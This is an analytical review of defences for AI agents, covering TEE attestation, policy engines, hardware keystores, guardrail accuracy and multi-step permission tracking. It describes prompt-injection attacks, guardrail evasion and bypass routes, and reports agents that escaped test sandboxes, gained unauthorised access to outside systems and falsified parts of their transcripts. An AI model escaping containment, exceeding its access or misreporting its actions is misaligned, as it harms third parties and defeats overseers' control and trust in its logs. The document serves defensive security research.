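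The conclusion about companies that own their servers would change if chipmakers sold server processors whose encryption varies on every write and whose memory can detect old data, and if independent researchers then tried and failed to break them with interposers. Chuang and colleagues say that combining such guarantees with large amounts of memory needs more research. Arm CCA has not yet had a comparable test on cloud servers, so fewer published attacks would be weak evidence of its strength.

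The best evidence that the isolation holds against an administrator with remote access would be a few years in which researchers found no new way to forge reports or alter protected memory from software. In 2026 they published at least four such attacks on AMD alone. Even the case for trusting a company that rents its machines would be weaker if a software attack forged reports from well-guarded cloud machines on fully updated processors from both Intel and AMD.

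## Whether protected checks control the agent

Suppose the isolation holds, and neither an administrator nor the machine's owner can touch the company's policy engine. The bank could still receive a fraudulent payment. An attestation shows that genuine hardware loaded a particular program, but the bank's safety depends on three claims:

- Integrity: nobody altered the check or its rules.
- Mediation: every payment passed through the check.
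- Correctness: the check gave the right verdict.

Each claim can fail while the others hold. If an old settings file contains the bank password, the agent can pay an invoice directly, without the policy engine receiving a request. If a clerk adds a fraudster to the supplier list, the engine checks and approves the payment. A TEE protects integrity but not correctness. It helps with mediation only if the agent needs something it can get only through the check, such as a key or a network connection.

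### Locking the keys behind the check

A company can force an agent through a check in two ways. It can block the agent's direct network access, as Omega does, so that every request goes through a gateway. It can also withhold credentials from the agent, so that a bank, for example, rejects any payment the agent sends directly. Withholding credentials works even if the agent finds an unexpected way onto the internet, but it protects only the services that require a credential. An agent may be able to post a customer list on a public website without a password, so a company worried about leaks has to control the network too.

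Ordinary software protects credentials poorly. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) describes three common storage methods: a plain file, a software vault that releases the key when a program needs it, and an isolated container that receives the key only while it runs. All three leave the key in ordinary memory at some point, where privileged software can read it. The paper cites a case from early 2026 in which a hostile email made OpenClaw, the agent Jin and colleagues used in their tests, reveal private keys in under five minutes.

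Sambrook and Sovio instead use a hardware keystore, a chip or device that creates a key, signs with it on request and never releases it. The agent can no longer leak the key, but an attacker can still mislead the agent into requesting a signature on the wrong document, and the keystore will grant any request that arrives in a valid session. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none.

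Their system therefore checks each request before it reaches the keystore. An operator who has already approved the exact document registers its hash before the agent reads anything, using a function the agent cannot call. The system then refuses to sign any document with a different hash, and this check takes less than a millisecond. An agent that has to fix a bug and sign the result must write the fix first, so there is no hash to register beforehand. In that case, a language model judges whether the request fits the user's original instruction, and then a person has to approve it. If nobody answers in time, the system refuses the request.

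In tests with hidden instructions, attacks succeeded in 18.1% of 144 trials without these checks and in none with them. The weakest part is the language model that judges requests, because it is given a file's name and size but not its contents. When Sambrook and Sovio named a substitute document "contract_v2_final_approved.txt" instead of the expected "contract.txt", the model approved it in all 60 trials. The guarantee therefore comes from the registered hash or from the person. A company that pays suppliers could use the registered hash, which is the stronger of the two, because a clerk who approves an invoice can register its recipient and amount in advance.

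The checks run as ordinary software, and Sambrook and Sovio exclude attackers who control the operating system. Such an attacker could not copy the key but could presumably skip the checks and ask the keystore to sign. A TEE can close this gap by holding both the key and the checks.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a design for agents that log in to online services, in which a separate program holds the keys, enforces limits on the agent and signs its requests. It ranks set-ups on four levels by how well they protect the keys and the agent's code. Keys in ordinary software get the lowest level, and keys in a security chip surrounded by ordinary software get the second highest. The top level requires a TEE that also isolates the agent's code.

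Each of the agent's keys works for only one service. The software that runs the agent takes the service's address from the live encrypted connection rather than from the model. So if the model misidentifies a fraudulent site as the bank, it still cannot give that site a login that the bank would accept.

### A payment that needs the protected key

A company and its bank could combine these ideas as follows:

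1. The TEE creates a signing key and puts a hash of the public half in its attestation report. The bank checks the report and records the public key.
2. The bank stops accepting any other credential for payments from that account.
3. The agent proposes a payment. If the rules allow it, the policy engine signs the recipient, the amount and a serial number.
4. The bank checks that the signature matches the payment and refuses any serial number it has seen before.

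The engine has to sign the details of the payment, because if it signed only a general permission to pay, the agent could get approval for one invoice and pay another. In EHV, Sharma's proposed system, an access token covers a class of actions for one epoch, so EHV relies on token masking to restrict each action. EHV also ties the token to the TEE's measurement, which stops a compromised host from stealing and reusing it.

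An attestation of the policy engine does not show what else the agent holds, so only the bank can ensure that no other credential works. Forough and colleagues sketch a similar boundary, with the credentials and tool checks inside one attested TEE and the tools outside it. They present it as a conceptual picture and do not claim that current systems provide all of these properties end to end.

### Ways round an intact check

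An agent may be able to bypass a check without leaving the TEE. In Proof-of-Guardrail, the agent shares its enclave with a small attestation server, which returns a signed document containing any text it receives. An agent that could run commands in the enclave could presumably send the server a reply that the guardrail had never screened and get back a document with a genuine signature and a matching measurement.

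Limiting developers to prompts, as Jin and colleagues suggest, may not be enough. OpenClaw can use many tools, and a developer could run commands through a prompt if one of those tools allows it. The wrapper would therefore also have to remove such tools or put a barrier between the agent and the attestation server.

Agents also got out of supposedly isolated tests in 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents in cybersecurity tests reached the internet through a shared service they were allowed to use, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026)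 reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this access to a misconfigured test environment run by another company.

Running the test controls in a TEE would probably not have prevented any of this. Nobody had to hide the controls from a dishonest operator. The agents got out through connections that the controls left open, and a TEE would have protected the controls without closing those connections. Stricter limits on the network and shared services would have helped much more.

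A protected log might not have helped either. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, in some cases by making it look as if they had run a different command. If a logger in a TEE had received only the false command, it would have saved that one. The logger has to record what the machine executes, at a point the agent cannot reach.

### What Omega's rules stopped

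Bodea and colleagues tested Omega's rules against five types of attack. For each type, they used 20 user requests and repeated the test 10 times. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b and could call simulated tools on three servers. The tools reported whether the agent had used them maliciously, because the researchers found the model's own reports unreliable.

| Attack | Hidden instruction | Rule | Success without rules |
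|---|---|---|---|
| Leak data | Email the user's API keys to an outsider | Send only to listed addresses | 99.5% |
| Repeat an action | Buy a second guitar | Buy only once | 90% |
| Open a forbidden file | Read another file first | Open only listed files | 100% |
| Use a privileged tool | Show the user's credentials | No rule allows this tool, so Omega refuses | 99.5% |
| Change the plan | Add 1,000 to a money transfer | Ask the user to confirm | 100% |

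Bodea and colleagues wrote their own attacks and placed the hostile text directly in the model's context. On average, about 98% of the attacks succeeded without rules, and none succeeded with them. The 98% is much higher than the 18.1% that Sambrook and Sovio measured, partly because attack success depends on the model and on how the attacker words the instruction. The test was demanding because the rules had to stop almost every attack without help from the model.

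The researchers knew the attacks when they wrote the rules, and each rule blocks exactly what its attack requires. Repeating the test adds little evidence, since a rule that blocks a second guitar in the first run will block it in the tenth. The result is therefore evidence only that five rules stop five known attacks. Nobody tried to defeat the rules after reading them, for example by hiding an API key in an email to an approved address.

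The money transfer is the least certain case, because Omega leaves the decision to the user. The attack changes a $125 transfer to $1,125, and a user who confirms dozens of requests a day may not notice. Having the user enter the amount in the policy beforehand would be safer, because Omega could then reject any other amount.

The company also needs the agent to finish its work. Bodea and colleagues measured this as the share of requests that led to the correct tool call.

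| Model | No attack | Attack without rules | Attack with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 99% | 71.2% | 81% |
| Qwen3-32B | 87% | 63% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8-billion-parameter version) | 76% | 18.3% | 27.3% |

The rules help because a refused agent can try something else, but they recover only about a third of what gpt-oss-120b loses under attack, and less for the other two models. An attacker who cannot steal anything could still make about a fifth of the tasks fail, which in the payment example would mean unpaid invoices and extra work for staff.

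The middle column also suggests that users may not notice a successful attack. Without rules, about 98% of the attacks on gpt-oss-120b worked, yet the agent made the correct call for 71.2% of requests. If both figures describe the same runs, the agent did what both the user and the attacker wanted in at least 69% of them. In those runs, the user would have seen the task completed and had little reason to look further.

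Bodea and colleagues tested the rules only during attacks, so it is unclear how often they would block ordinary work. A list of approved servers that is too short would stop attacks but also frustrate the agent's users. Because Omega refuses anything that no rule allows, misspelling a tool's name in a rule usually blocks the tool, and users will soon notice. But if the name is misspelled only in the part that counts calls, the count stays at zero and the limit never applies. Nobody may notice that mistake until an attacker exploits it, and a TEE would protect the misspelled rule like any other.

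### A genuine guardrail that misses half the unsafe messages

Guardrails that use a language model make mistakes even when nobody attacks them. Jin and colleagues measured the accuracy of Llama Guard 3 on ToxicChat, a set of conversations with a chatbot. It caught 54% of the unsafe messages (its recall), and 59% of the messages it flagged were in fact unsafe (its precision). The usual way to combine the two is the F1 score:

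F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.59 × 0.54 ÷ 1.13 ≈ 0.56.

Llama Guard did better on safe messages, with an F1 score of 0.88 out of a possible 1, but it wrongly flagged 11% of them. Loki, the fact checker, caught 81% of the false answers but accepted only 61% of the true ones.

In ordinary use, most of the flagged messages could be harmless. Judging from the published figures, about 23% of the test messages were unsafe. Suppose a service receives 10,000 messages and 1% are unsafe. At the same error rates, Llama Guard would catch 54 of the 100 unsafe messages and flag 1,089 of the 9,900 safe ones, so about 95% of its alarms would be false. A company that blocked every flagged message would annoy many customers and might be tempted to loosen the guardrail.

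A better classifier would make fewer mistakes in Jin and colleagues' system, but every message it missed would still come with a valid proof that the guardrail had screened it. They were not trying to improve guardrails.

A dishonest developer can also cause such mistakes on purpose. The guardrail's code must be public for users to verify it, so the developer can run a private copy and rewrite a misleading answer until the copy accepts it. The developer then writes the agent's prompt to produce similar answers. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that gets past its guardrail this way and offers users false advice while still presenting a valid proof.

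This is a serious weakness because the system is meant to bind this kind of developer. Keeping the guardrail secret would make rehearsal harder, but users would then have to trust an auditor who had seen the code. Publishing a fixed list does little harm, because a fraudster who reads the company's approved account numbers still cannot add one. For actions that can be described exactly, such as payments, a list is therefore a better subject for public proof than a classifier, but it cannot judge whether financial advice is misleading.

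### Permitted steps that add up to harm

Even a correct rule can allow a harmful action, such as the permitted dose in EHV that hurts a patient who takes another drug. The rules also cannot enforce a limit that their author left out. For high-stakes actions, Sharma recommends further checks on the meaning of the action and a way to refer difficult cases to a person.

The problem is worse when an agent takes several steps. An attacker can divide a harmful task into tool calls that each look harmless, even if the agent would refuse the whole task when asked directly. *AgentLAB* (2026) tests agents against this method. Suppose the payment agent may update suppliers' bank details and pay approved suppliers. On Monday, a forged letter leads it to change a supplier's account number. On Tuesday, it pays the supplier's genuine invoice, and the money goes to the forger. The policy engine approved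 both actions because each was within the rules.

Tripathi and colleagues argue that security therefore depends on the whole sequence of actions an agent takes. They call an agent capable if at least one sequence reaches the goal, and reliable only if every action in the sequence it chooses obeys the rules. Their software checks each new action against a record that includes the data the agent may see, the money it has spent and the approvals it has received.

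The same record has to follow a task from one agent to another. Otherwise, a payment agent that may not change bank details could ask a second agent to change them. Tripathi and colleagues prevent this by narrowing permissions whenever one agent calls another:

tools for this task = caller's tools ∩ second agent's tools.

The second agent can use only tools that both agents may use. It also inherits the caller's requirements for human approval. Its budget can shrink but not grow. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes another system, FORGE, whose rules can depend on the events that led to an action and can apply across several agents.

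Rules like these could stop the forged-letter fraud, for example by requiring a phone call to the supplier before the first payment to a new account. But somebody has to think of that rule first, and the policy engine needs a complete history to apply it. A TEE can help protect the history from tampering, provided the design also prevents rollback. The history can still be incomplete. If two policy engines each receive half of the agent's actions, one can approve the change of account and the other the payment, without the phone call. If a clerk changes the account number in the accounting software, that change never passes through the policy engine, so the engine doesn't require the call.
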